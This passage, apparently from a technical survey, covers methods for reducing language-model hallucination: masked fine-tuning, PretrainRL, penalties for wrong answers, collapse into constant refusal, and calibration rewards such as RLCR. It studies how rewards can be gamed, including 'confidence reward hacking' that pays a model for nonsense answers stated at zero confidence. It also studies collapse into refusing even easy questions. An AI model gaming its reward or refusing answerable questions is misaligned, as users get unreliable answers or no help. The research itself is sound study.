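| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained, though right before | Other abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0% | 22.0% | not applicable | 0.9% |
| Knowledge probing | 64.3% | 6.9% | 13.4% | 15.4% |
| VeriFY, no masking | 70.5% | 6.6% | 8.0% | 14.9% |
| VeriFY, minimal masking | 74.3% | 9.7% | 4.8% | 11.2% |
| VeriFY, span masking | 74.7% | 10.0% | 4.5% | 10.8% |

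Altinisik and colleagues report reductions across models of 9.7% to 53.3% in hallucination and 0.4% to 5.7% in recall. These ranges are hard to match with their main TriviaQA results, in which the two masked versions removed between 32% and 76% of wrong answers across eight models. The paper defines recall as right answers divided by the total of right answers and unnecessary abstentions. By this definition, recall fell from a nominal 100% to between 85.0% and 94.3%. The share of questions answered correctly fell by 1.1 to 6.2 percentage points, which is closer to the reported reduction in recall.

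The advantage of minimal masking over knowledge probing also depends on the user's priorities. On NQ-Open, a set of questions people had typed into Google, Gemma 2 9B had 86.9% recall with minimal masking and 60.2% with knowledge probing. But when the model did answer, it was right more often with knowledge probing (70.5% against 64.3%). Knowledge probing, though cruder, may still be better for a user who would much rather have no answer than a wrong one.

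The masking's contribution is less clear. Minimal masking raised the paper's combined score of precision and recall for all eight models, but only by 0.5 to 1.8 points. Span masking raised it for seven and lowered it slightly for Qwen2.5 3B. For five of the eight models, training without masking led to fewer wrong answers than minimal masking did. This is hard to square with the idea that unmasked training teaches falsehoods, which should lead to more wrong answers.

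A more basic limitation is how Altinisik and colleagues filtered the data. They kept an example only if the first answer was right and the revised one agreed with it, or if the first was wrong and the revised one disagreed, so they discarded examples where the model gave the same wrong answer twice. In the remaining data, answers that agree are always correct, but in use they can both be wrong. The model never practises abstaining on the errors it makes consistently, which are the ones the check is least likely to catch.

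### Making true answers more probable

Abstaining prevents a false statement but leaves the user without an answer. *PretrainRL* (Liu, Lv and colleagues, 2026) tries to teach the model the missing fact instead. The paper attributes many errors to the unequal frequency of facts in pretraining text. If "Brand A shoes are red" appears 1,000 times as often as "Brand B shoes are blue", a model may learn to continue "shoes are" with "red" regardless of the brand. It then gives the false answer "red" a high probability for Brand B and the true answer "blue" a low one.

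Their method works on facts in the form of a subject, a relation and an object, such as Paris, capital of, France. The correct object is the preferred answer. To find the rejected ones, they use beam search, which follows several of the most probable continuations at once, and remove the correct answer from the list. What remains are the false answers that the model is most likely to give. Training then minimises

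$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PretrainRL}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{CT}}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CT}}$ is the ordinary next-token loss on the true statement and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Despite the name, Liu, Lv and colleagues apply this in a further round of training to models that have already been through pretraining, but not through later stages such as instruction tuning.

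The second term is there because training can lower the DPO loss without making the true answer more likely. Suppose the true answer starts at 1% and a false one at 40%, and training moves them to 0.9% and 4%. The true answer's log-probability has changed by −0.11 and the false answer's by −2.30, a gap of 2.20 in favour of the true answer. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.589 although the true answer has become less probable. The probability taken from the false answer has gone to other answers, which may be just as false. The next-token loss penalises the drop in the true answer's probability because it depends on that probability alone.

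On PopQA, whose questions cover many obscure subjects, the accuracies were as follows:

| Model | Before training | DPO alone | Next-token loss alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 13.1% | 9.7% | 30.0% | 37.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 16.3% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 48.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 23.7% | 15.7% | 13.4% | 50.2% |

DPO alone left all three models worse than before. For Qwen3 4B, the share of questions with a correct answer among the beam search results fell from 31.6% to 18.1%, while the combined loss raised it to 66.4%. DPO may have made false answers less likely without making true ones more likely. On a second dataset, drawn from Wikidata, DPO alone helped, raising Llama 3 8B from 27.6% to 54.4%. The combination was the most accurate in every case. The fall for Llama 3 under the next-token loss alone is strange, given how much the same loss helped the other two models. It suggests that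 the results are sensitive to the training setup.

PretrainRL needs the correct answer for every fact it teaches, so it adds knowledge but doesn't stop a model from guessing in general. The best model in the table still gets about half of the questions wrong, and the objective doesn't encourage it to abstain on those.

### Whose text to train on

FLAME and VeriFY both train on the model's own answers because outside text may contain facts that the model doesn't know. In VeriFY, Altinisik and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5 7B on examples generated by Gemma 2 9B. Qwen then almost never abstained, and 69.2% of its answers were right, barely more than the 67.6% before training. When it was trained on its own examples, about 86% were right. Gemma's examples record what Gemma was unsure about, and Qwen had apparently learned the form of the check without connecting it to its own uncertainty.

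However, the text a model generates also contains its mistakes. In *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) trained six open models with GRPO, rewarding only the final answer. They collected false statements from the reasoning in rewarded responses and turned each into a multiple-choice question. After training, the models chose the false statement 4.8 percentage points more often on average, compared with 0.2 points for false statements on questions outside the training set. Whether the model had retracted the statement later in its reasoning made almost no difference. The effect may differ in supervised fine-tuning, and a model that chooses a false statement from a list may not make it unprompted. Still, this is better evidence for VeriFY's masking than VeriFY's own comparison, and a reason to check FLAME's self-generated demonstrations before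 training on them.

### Labels for single tokens

In *Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for Faithful Generation Under Distribution Shift*, Huang, Carvalho and colleagues (2026) label individual tokens rather than whole sentences. Their method, TOPL, uses summaries with inserted errors, such as "October" in place of "November", so they know exactly which tokens are wrong. They attach a small classifier to one of the model's middle layers and train it, together with a small set of parameters added to the model, to predict whether each token is good or bad. After training, they discard the classifier and merge the added parameters into the model, which then writes summaries as usual.

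They tested TOPL on 11 summarisation datasets outside the training data, and another model scored how well each summary matched its source. For Qwen3 8B, TOPL scored 0.871, compared with 0.853 for supervised fine-tuning, 0.847 for DPO and 0.843 for a version of TOPL with one label per summary. TOPL also scored highest on Gemma 3 4B, but not on Llama 3.1 8B.

Part of the gain on Qwen may have little to do with the labels, because the model improved over its starting point even when Huang and colleagues assigned them at random. Random labels substantially harmed the other two models, as one would expect if the labels matter. The experiments measure faithfulness to a supplied document, so they leave open whether token labels would help a model recall facts about the world. Labels for that purpose would be much harder to get, since a verifier would have to find the exact words that make a claim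 false.

### Fixed or refreshed data

FLAME generates its preference pairs once, so they match the model's outputs less closely as training changes it. For example, the probability of a false answer may have fallen from 30% to 1% since the data were collected, so lowering it further achieves little, while a new false answer with a probability of 20% appears in no pair. Refusal data can also go out of date. If a developer later trains the model to answer a question correctly, an old example may still train it to answer "I don't know."

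FactAlign instead samples new answers from the current model between rounds. This keeps the labels relevant, but the verifier has to score every new batch, which offsets some of the computation saved by working offline. Repeated rounds can also make the verifier's mistakes harder to undo. Once the model has stopped mentioning Elsa Varn's bees, new samples won't contain the claim for a better verifier to mark as correct.

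## Rewards for short answers that make abstaining worthwhile

In reinforcement learning, training pairs can't go out of date, because the model writes new answers at every step and the verifier scores them immediately. What the model learns depends on how many points each verdict is worth. How to set these points is easiest to study with short factual questions, because each response is correct, wrong or an abstention.

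### How a binary reward encourages guessing

Ordinary RLVR uses a binary reward, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so guessing never scores lower than abstaining, as in the birthday example.

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured the effect on questions that have no answer. They trained four open models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on about 40,000 competition maths problems. In every prompt, they instructed the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. On a set of unanswerable word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained 30% of the time before training and 8% afterwards. Across all four models and three test sets, abstention rates after training ranged from 0% to 16%.

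The researchers then replaced 10% of the training problems with versions that o3-mini, an OpenAI model, had made unanswerable, for example by deleting a key number. The model earned its point on these by abstaining. After this training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained on 85% of the unanswerable word problems and, although it had trained only on maths, on 99% of a set of unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located. Its accuracy on five sets of solvable maths problems fell by 0 to 7 percentage points. The smallest model's abstention rate on the word problems rose only from 0% to 4%, and it needed a larger share of unanswerable problems in training.

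This remedy covers only questions that have no answer. When a question has an answer the model doesn't know, the reward still treats abstaining like an error. Shi and colleagues also tested accuracy only on maths, so the 99% could be partly because the model had started to refuse factual questions in general.

Users of commercial models saw a similar pattern in April 2025. OpenAI tests for hallucination with PersonQA, a set of questions about people based on publicly available facts, and its report on the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini compared them with the older o1. Willison (2025) quotes the results:

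| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% |

If both columns are shares of all the questions, o3 answered 92% of them and o1 63%. Although o3 got more questions right, a smaller share of its answers was correct (64% against 75%). A binary reward would produce this pattern, but the figures alone don't prove that it did. Willison doubted that the result deserved dozens of headlines and pointed out that OpenAI had shared few details of the benchmark.

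In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested o3 and GPT-5 on four sets of factual questions. On average, GPT-5 gave fewer wrong answers than o3 (28.3% compared with 32.7%) and nearly as many correct ones (65.1% compared with 66.7%). GPT-5 apparently abstained on some questions where o3 would have guessed.

### A penalty for wrong answers

To make abstaining worthwhile, a developer can give 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and $-L$ for a wrong answer. If the model's best guess has a probability $q$ of being correct, answering earns on average

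$$q \cdot 1 + (1-q)\cdot(-L) = (1+L)\,q - L$$

Abstaining earns 0, so answering pays only if

$$q > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

The right-hand side is the confidence threshold. For an answer with a 60% chance of being correct, the penalties compare as follows:

| Penalty $L$ | Confidence threshold | Average reward for answering at 60% | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.6 | Answer |
| 1 | 0.50 | +0.2 | Answer |
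| 3 | 0.75 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 9 | 0.90 | −3.0 | Abstain |

The penalty should depend on how much harm an error would do. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), which calls this kind of training Reinforced Hesitation, suggests a penalty of 1 for homework help and 100 for medical diagnosis. A penalty of 100 corresponds to a confidence threshold of about 99%.

If a correct answer earns $r_c$, an abstention $r_a$ and a wrong answer $r_w$, the confidence threshold for answering is $(r_a - r_w)/(r_c - r_w)$. This depends only on the gaps between the rewards, so adding the same number to all three leaves it unchanged, as does doubling them. Raising the reward for abstaining has the same effect on the threshold as a suitable increase in the penalty for a wrong answer.

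The threshold describes when abstaining would earn more reward than answering. A model can follow it only if its internal state distinguishes likely errors from likely successes.

### When the verifier makes mistakes

The derivation assumes that the verifier is always right. Suppose instead that it accepts correct answers at a rate $a$ and wrong ones at a rate $b$. The chance that it accepts an answer is then $qa + (1-q)b$, or $b + q(a-b)$. The model earns its reward from the verdict, so it is this chance that has to exceed $L/(1+L)$. As long as $a$ is greater than $b$, answering pays if

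$$q > \frac{\dfrac{L}{1+L} - b}{a-b}$$

With $L = 1$, $a = 0.7$ and $b = 0.05$, the threshold is $(0.5 - 0.05)/0.65$, or about 0.69. The developer meant the model to answer whenever it is more likely right than wrong, but the strict verifier makes it withhold answers with a 60% chance of being correct. A lenient verifier that accepts 95% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones lowers the threshold to about 0.31.

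If the penalty is large, a strict verifier can make abstaining the better choice however likely the answer is to be correct. At $L = 3$, the first verifier gives a threshold of 1.08, which no probability can reach. In general, answering never beats abstaining if $L/(1+L)$ is at least $a$, and always does if it is below $b$. So if a verifier rejects 15% of correct answers, answering never beats abstaining under a penalty meant to set a 90% threshold.

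A developer who has measured both rates can correct for them. For a true threshold of 0.5 with the strict verifier, $L/(1+L)$ must equal $0.05 + 0.5 \times 0.65 = 0.375$, so $L = 0.6$. This works only if the verifier makes mistakes equally often on every kind of answer. A rule that compares text probably rejects correct descriptions more often than correct dates, so the model would still learn to be too cautious about some subjects.

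### TruthRL

Wei and colleagues tested the three-way reward with $L = 1$. They used GRPO to train Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on factual questions from the CRAG benchmark, with another language model as the verifier. For comparison, they trained the same models with a binary reward that scored abstentions as errors. They also applied R-Tuning, the supervised method that replaces the answers to unknown questions with refusals.

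The table gives Llama's averages over CRAG and three other sets of questions, with and without retrieved documents in the prompt:

| Training | Correct, with documents | Wrong, with documents | Abstained, with documents | Correct, without | Wrong, without | Abstained, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| R-Tuning | 40.1% | 48.8% | 11.1% | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |
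| Binary reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| Three-way reward | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

The binary reward eliminated abstention, as the theory predicts. Without documents, the abstention rate fell by nearly 15 points, while correct answers rose by about 5 points and wrong answers by 10. The three-way reward produced far fewer wrong answers than the binary reward, but also fewer correct ones. With documents, its rate of wrong answers was 28.9 points lower and its rate of correct answers 7.8 points lower.

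GRPO suits this reward because each group provides an estimate of $q$. If a group of $G$ responses contains $C$ correct and $W$ wrong answers, its average reward is $(C - LW)/G$. An abstention has a positive advantage when this average is below zero, and this happens when $C/(C+W)$ is below $L/(1+L)$. The model therefore learns to abstain on questions where the fraction of its answers that are correct is below this threshold. With $L = 1$, a group discourages abstaining only when it has more correct answers than wrong ones, although Wei and colleagues describe any group with a correct answer as discouraging it.

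The model trained with the three-way reward seems to abstain mainly on questions that are too hard for it. On a subset of CRAG questions that almost no method answered correctly, it abstained 84.5% of the time, while the model trained with the binary reward gave a wrong answer to nearly all of them. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the three-way model abstained on only 2.7% and got 84.6% right, slightly more than before training. The model trained with R-Tuning generalised much worse, refusing 91.3% of the same problems.

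Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining while keeping +1 for correct answers and −1 for wrong ones. These are the results on CRAG with documents:

| Reward for abstaining | Implied threshold | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

They conclude that 0 is the best choice, but they rank the models by the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones. The reward in the middle row uses the same formula, so the comparison favours that row. For a user who minds an error three times as much, the score would be the correct share minus three times the wrong share, and the bottom row would win with +3.1 points against −1.6.

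The choice of verifier mattered more than any of these settings. When Wei and colleagues replaced the language model verifier with a simple rule, the trained model answered 3.6% of the questions, all wrongly, and abstained on the rest. They attribute the difference to the language model verifier's ability to recognise partly correct answers. A more specific possibility is that the rule accepted fewer than half of the correct answers. By the formula for faulty verifiers with $L = 1$, this would make abstaining the best response to every question. Wei and colleagues don't report how many correct answers their rule rejected, so this is a guess.

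*FaithRL* (2026), by another group, found a smaller benefit. Llama 3.1 8B gave wrong answers to 16.1% of questions on average when trained with plain GRPO and 13.1% when trained with TruthRL, and it got about 81% right with either method. The model could answer most of these questions, so the penalty had fewer guesses to discourage.

### Rewards that use more than the final answer

Atmakuru and Goyal found that a reward for the final answer alone can also reinforce false statements in the reasoning. *KnowRL* (2025) addresses this by adding a factual check on the reasoning to the reward. It is meant for models that reason at length before answering, which often hallucinate severely. A 7-billion-parameter model's rate of incorrect answers on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, fell by 20.3%, and its performance on difficult science and maths questions remained strong. But a fall in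 incorrect answers can come from more knowledge or more abstention, so this figure doesn't show that the model's reasoning became more truthful.

*FAITH* (2026) instead makes the reward depend on the model's knowledge. It assigns each question one of four knowledge states, based on whether the model has the relevant knowledge and how it behaves when it answers. Given this state, a reward model scores each response for correctness and appropriate uncertainty. The language model trains on these scores using PPO with a KL penalty. A separate classifier learns to predict the state from the question, which saves time at inference.

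This gives more detailed feedback than a binary reward, but it brings back a trained reward model and its mistakes. The labels for that model mark a response as correct if it contains the reference answer or is contained in it. Amatya and colleagues link this rule to the short answers of their FAITH model.

The GRPO group itself provides information about which questions the model can answer, and this information is easier to get. *CalibraRL* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the reward for abstaining according to the other responses to the same question. It starts by treating every possible accuracy as equally likely and updates this estimate with each correct or wrong answer in the group. The reward for abstaining rises with the probability that the model's accuracy on the question is below 50%, up to 0.5. If the group contains one wrong answer and the rest are abstentions, each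 abstention receives +0.25. With six wrong answers, it receives +0.49. With six correct answers, it receives −0.49, because the model can evidently answer the question.

### Collapse into constant refusal

A model that refuses every question earns 0 under the three-way reward, which is better than answering everything if most of its answers are wrong. The best policy is to answer only the questions it can get right, but training can end with the model refusing everything before it has learned which questions those are.

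*KARL* (2026) calls this the "abstention trap" and traces it to groups that contain only wrong answers and abstentions, which have the most influence on how the model learns to abstain. In such a group, an abstention has a positive advantage as long as it earns more than an error, whatever the exact reward. Once a group contains only abstentions, the model stops learning from that question. The paper addresses this by training in two stages, first to find out what the model can answer and then to adjust when it abstains.

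Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain why the KL penalty doesn't prevent the collapse. They describe the decision to answer as a single number $v$, such that the model answers with probability $\sigma(v)$. During training $v$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = \sigma'(v)\,\Big[(1+L)\,q - L - \beta\,(v - v_0)\Big]$$

The first part of the bracket is the average reward for answering, and the last part is the pull of the KL penalty towards the starting value $v_0$. The factor in front, $\sigma'(v) = \sigma(v)\,(1-\sigma(v))$, multiplies both. It is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, but about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time and 0.0001 when it answers 0.01%. The push back towards answering therefore weakens as the model approaches constant refusal.

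If the model had a separate $v$ for each question, this would do little harm. Each $v$ would settle at $v_0$ plus the average reward for answering divided by $\beta$. When $\beta$ is small, that value is on the correct side of the threshold for nearly every question. But a language model uses the same parameters for all its decisions, so losses on hard questions also make it less likely to answer easy ones.

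In the cases Che and colleagues analyse, collapse requires three conditions:

- answering every question loses points on average;
- the questions share a limited internal signal for deciding whether to answer;
- abstaining is something the model chooses during training.

For example, suppose $L$ is 4.5 and a model has a 90% chance of being correct on the easy half of the questions and a 20% chance on the hard half. An answer to an easy question earns 0.45 points on average, and an answer to a hard one loses 3.4. Answering everything loses about 1.5 points per question, while answering only the easy half would gain 0.23. In a simulation with these numbers and a strong internal signal, the best possible policy answered 46.9% of the questions, but the trained model answered none.

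The same factor, $\sigma'(v)$, determines the speed of the collapse. When the probability of answering, $p$, is small, $\sigma'(v)$ is roughly $p$. It slows the change in $v$ and also determines how much a change in $v$ affects $p$. So $p$ shrinks at a rate proportional to $p^2$ and therefore falls roughly as $1/t$, where $t$ is the training time. Each halving takes twice as long as the one before. Che and colleagues prove a more careful version, in which the average loss from answering lies between constant multiples of $1/(t \log^2 t)$ and $1/t$ for a long stretch of training. On a chart, the average reward climbs from below zero towards zero, which a developer could easily mistake for progress.

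The researchers observed the collapse in Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained on a mixture of easy and hard trivia questions. On 500 easy questions outside the training set, the median probability of answering fell from 100% to 0.8% or less within ten training steps, in all three runs. When forced to answer those questions, the model was still right 94% to 97% of the time, so lost knowledge did not explain the collapse. The median probability of answering stayed at 100% in control runs without the reward signal from the hard questions, which shows that this signal caused the collapse. In a single run, a 7-billion-parameter model collapsed just as quickly, then began to answer again after more than 6,000 steps.

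GRPO adds another problem when answers become rare. If one response in a group of 64 gives an answer and the other 63 abstain, the answer's advantage is +7.9 if it is correct and −7.9 if it is wrong, regardless of $L$. Training therefore encourages answers with more than a 50% chance of being correct, even if the developer set a penalty of 4.5 to require 82%. As a result, a model that abstains on nearly every question can start guessing on questions where the penalty was meant to make it abstain.

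To avoid the collapse, Che and colleagues remove abstention from training. The model answers every question and reports its confidence, and the reward combines correctness with a score for the accuracy of that report. The application withholds answers with confidence below the threshold only when the model is in use. With this reward, the share of questions that the 1.5-billion-parameter model answered rose from 47% to between 78% and 81%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The researchers read the confidence from the model's internal state, so the result may not apply to confidence that a model states in words.

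TruthRL used a three-way reward and didn't collapse, which the theory needs to explain. Che and colleagues suggest that TruthRL's questions may have been easy enough that answering everything earned more reward than always abstaining. This fits Llama with documents, which began with more correct answers than wrong ones on CRAG (48.8% against 43.5%). It fits Qwen2.5 7B without documents less well, because that model began with 30.6% correct and 48.1% wrong. After training, it still answered about a third of the questions, and roughly three-quarters of those answers were correct. Che and colleagues also chose their training questions to meet the first condition, and their model's first token determined whether it answered. In ordinary training, a model can reason before answering or abstaining, so the collapse may be slower or less complete.

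The first condition is probably common, though. Che and colleagues cite a 2025 benchmark on which at least 33 of more than 36 leading models scored below zero with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, meaning they gave more wrong answers than correct ones.

### One model for every threshold

With a fixed penalty, a developer has to train one model for homework and another for medical diagnosis. Stating the threshold in the prompt would be more practical. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, tried this with Qwen3-4B-Instruct and maths problems. For each training example they drew a threshold $t$ at random between 0 and 1. The prompt stated $t$ and the penalty for a wrong answer, $t/(1-t)$, which is the value of $L$ that makes $t$ the threshold.

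The model abstained and erred at about the same rates whatever threshold the prompt contained, and it abstained too often even at a threshold of 0, where a wrong answer carries no penalty. Wu and colleagues concluded that random thresholds made the training signal too noisy, and they turned to rewards for stated confidence instead. *Honesty over Accuracy* gives another possible reason, that a single model lacks the capacity to follow every penalty at once. Yet Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *I-CALM* that some models respond to stated rewards without being trained to.

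He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, found a simpler explanation in GRPO's arithmetic. If a group contains only two different rewards, a larger penalty increases the gap between them and the standard deviation by the same factor, so dividing by the standard deviation cancels the change. Take a group of six abstentions and two errors:

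| Threshold | Reward for an error | Error's advantage in GRPO | Abstention's advantage in GRPO | Error's advantage without the division | Abstention's advantage without the division |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | −1.73 | +0.58 | −0.75 | +0.25 |
| 0.9 | −9 | −1.73 | +0.58 | −6.75 | +2.25 |

At a threshold of 0.9, the average reward is −2.25 and an error scores 6.75 points below it. Dividing that difference by the standard deviation of 3.90 gives −1.73. At a threshold of 0.5, an error scores 0.75 points below the average and the standard deviation is 0.43, which also gives −1.73. The model gets the same update in both cases, so training gives it no incentive to respond to the threshold in the prompt.

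Groups that include correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions preserve some of the difference between thresholds. If four of eight responses are correct, two are wrong and two are abstentions, the advantage of abstaining is −0.30 at a threshold of 0.5 and +0.42 at 0.9. But He and colleagues found that groups with all three outcomes were rare and became rarer during training. The same cancellation probably weakens CalibraRL's adjustable reward, which can have little effect in a group of only abstentions and similar errors.

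He and colleagues' method, RLEC, subtracts the average but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. This creates a new difficulty, because the penalty grows without limit as the threshold approaches 1, and a few examples with high thresholds can dominate an update. The researchers therefore multiply all three rewards by $(1-t)^b$:

$$R = \begin{cases} (1-t)^b & \text{correct} \\ 0 & \text{abstention} \\ -t\,(1-t)^{b-1} & \text{wrong} \end{cases}$$

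Multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the threshold at $t$. The rewards are unchanged when $b$ is 0. When $b$ is 1, a correct answer earns $1-t$ and a wrong one earns $-t$, so no penalty exceeds 1. In the group of six abstentions and two errors, setting $b$ to 1 makes the advantage of an error −0.38 at a threshold of 0.5 and −0.68 at 0.9. RLEC raises $b$ steadily from 0 to 1 during training, which gives the model a strong signal at first and more stable updates later.

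He and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 30,000 maths and factual questions, with thresholds up to 0.9, and tested it on eight benchmarks. As the threshold in the prompt rose from 0.1 to 0.9, abstention increased from about 19% to 49%, and accuracy on the answered questions increased from about 68% to 81%. The threshold had little effect on models trained with ordinary RLVR, TruthRL or Wu and colleagues' method. At a threshold of 0, where the model should always answer, RLEC's accuracy was 57.4%, close to ordinary RLVR's 58.2%.

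Further experiments support the explanation. When the researchers restored the division by the standard deviation, the model again behaved almost identically at every threshold. But removing the division wasn't enough by itself, since the model still failed to distinguish the thresholds when $b$ was fixed at 1. With $b$ fixed at 0, it distinguished them early, but its abstention rate fluctuated sharply.

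RLEC also avoided a collapse into refusal, although Che and colleagues saw one in training that, like RLEC, didn't divide by the standard deviation. This may be because RLEC's thresholds are random, and at the lower ones the model gets more reward by answering nearly everything.

The model doesn't always reach the accuracy that the prompt specifies. At a threshold of 0.9, its average accuracy is only 81%. The threshold rule is also stricter than a 90% average, because each answer should have at least a 90% chance of being correct.

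The shortfall is greatest on obscure facts. On SimpleQA Verified, a corrected version of SimpleQA, the model got only 4.8% of questions right when it had to answer them all. Across thresholds from 0 to 0.9, its accuracy on the questions it chose to answer fell short by an average of 38.1 points, compared with 38.9 for ordinary RLVR. Its average loss per question, with a reward of $1-t$ for a correct answer and a penalty of $t$ for an error, fell from 0.213 to 0.107. This suggests that it abstained more, but the answers it still gave were nearly as unreliable as before. He and colleagues point out that errors on such questions often come from missing knowledge, which leaves the model few correct answers to separate from the wrong ones. On competition maths, where the model can solve some of the problems, raising the threshold removed wrong answers much faster than correct ones.

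## Rewards for accurate statements of confidence

When a model abstains, the user can't tell whether it had a 45% chance of being right or no idea. The model could instead always give its best answer, together with a probability $c$ that the answer is correct. To train a model to do this, developers need a reward that is highest when $c$ matches the real chance.

### Scoring a stated probability

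A proper scoring rule is a way of scoring forecasts that gives the best expected score to a forecaster who states the true probability. Some rules that look sensible don't do this. Suppose the chance of rain is 70%, and the penalty is the gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 for rain and 0 for no rain. The average penalty is then 0.42 for a forecast of 70% but only 0.30 for a forecast of 100%, so a forecaster scores better by exaggerating. If the penalty is the square of the gap, which is called the Brier score, the average is 0.21 for a forecast of 70% and still 0.30 for a forecast of 100%.

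Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, combined it with the usual reward for correctness. They call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR. If $a$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = a - (c - a)^2$$

A correct answer therefore earns $1-(1-c)^2$ and a wrong one earns $-c^2$. If the answer's true chance of being correct is $q$, the expected reward is

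$$q\,\big[1-(1-c)^2\big] - (1-q)\,c^2 = 2qc - c^2 = q^2 - (c-q)^2$$

The average reward is highest at $c = q$, where it equals $q^2$. The model therefore gains both by stating its confidence accurately and by finding answers that are more likely to be right. A birthday with a 30% chance of being correct earns 0.09 on average if the model states 30%, and loses 0.27 on average if it states 90%. At a stated confidence of 0, right and wrong answers both earn 0, as an abstention does under the three-way reward.

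### When a wrong answer pays

The Brier penalty would not work without the reward for correctness. With the penalty alone, an answer that has probability $q$ of being correct, and states $q$ as its confidence, receives an average penalty of $q(1-q)$, which is 0.24 when $q$ is 60%. A nonsense answer with a stated confidence of 0 is perfectly calibrated and receives no penalty.

In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this confidence reward hacking. They consider any reward that gives $f(c)$ for a correct answer and $g(c)$ for a wrong one. Such a reward is non-hackable if $f$ rises and $g$ falls as $c$ increases, if the expected reward is always highest at $c = q$, and if the expected reward for an honest answer increases with $q$. The last condition removes the incentive to answer badly on purpose.

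A simple check is that a correct answer must never earn less than a wrong one stated with the same confidence, because under proper scoring the expected reward for honesty changes with $q$ at the rate $f(q) - g(q)$. Under RLCR, the difference between the two rewards is $2c$, which is never negative. If a developer doubles the squared penalty to encourage better calibration, the difference becomes $4c - 1$, which is negative when confidence is below 25%. Honest answering then earns an expected $2q^2 - q$, so the model does better by giving nonsense with zero confidence whenever $q$ is below 50%.

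The logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, gives $\ln c$ for a correct answer and $\ln(1-c)$ for a wrong one. Its penalty for a correct answer grows without limit as $c$ approaches 0, so no fixed bonus for correctness fully removes the problem. With a bonus of 1, nonsense given with zero confidence scores higher on average than any answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right.

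### From thresholds to probabilities

Rewards for stated confidence are closely related to the three-way reward for abstaining. Suppose the model faces the same question in many quizzes, each scored by the three-way reward with its own confidence threshold $t$, so that a wrong answer earns $-t/(1-t)$. Stating a confidence of $c$ amounts to answering in every quiz with a threshold below $c$ and abstaining in the others. If quizzes with threshold $t$ have weight $w(t)$, the total rewards are

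$$f(c) = \int_0^c w(t)\,dt, \qquad g(c) = -\int_0^c w(t)\,\frac{t}{1-t}\,dt$$

Tan and colleagues prove that this construction, which builds on work by Wu and colleagues, gives a non-hackable reward whenever the weights are positive and the first integral is finite. A model that overstates its confidence also answers in quizzes with thresholds between $q$ and $c$, where answering loses points on average, while one that understates its confidence skips quizzes where answering would have gained points.

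With the weight $w(t) = 2(1-t)$, the integrals become

$$f(c) = \int_0^c 2(1-t)\,dt = 1-(1-c)^2, \qquad g(c) = -\int_0^c 2t\,dt = -c^2$$

which is exactly the RLCR reward. The same link exists with the threshold-based training of He and colleagues. By the end of that training, a correct answer earns $1-t$ and a wrong one $-t$, and averaging these rewards evenly over all thresholds gives half the RLCR reward.

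The rewards depend on the weights. With equal weights, for example, a correct answer earns $c$ and a wrong one earns $c + \ln(1-c)$, so the penalty for a wrong answer grows without limit as the stated confidence $c$ approaches 1.

### Which rewards train well

Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 3B Instruct with different rewards on maths problems and on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several supplied passages. In a modified version of HotpotQA, they removed two passages at random, so the evidence was sometimes missing. The table gives the share of correct answers after training:

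| Reward | Non-hackable | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, hard | Modified HotpotQA, easy | Modified HotpotQA, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | Yes, but ignores $c$ | 32.3% | 41.9% | 62.7% | 21.0% |
| Brier penalty only | No | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness with doubled Brier penalty | No | 31.9% | 0.0% | 53.0% | 9.6% |
| Correctness plus logarithmic score | No | 27.5% | 0.0% | 20.2% | 2.0% |
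| RLCR | Yes | 31.2% | 39.8% | 63.2% | 20.3% |
| Equal weights | Yes | 31.7% | 29.2% | 61.1% | 19.2% |

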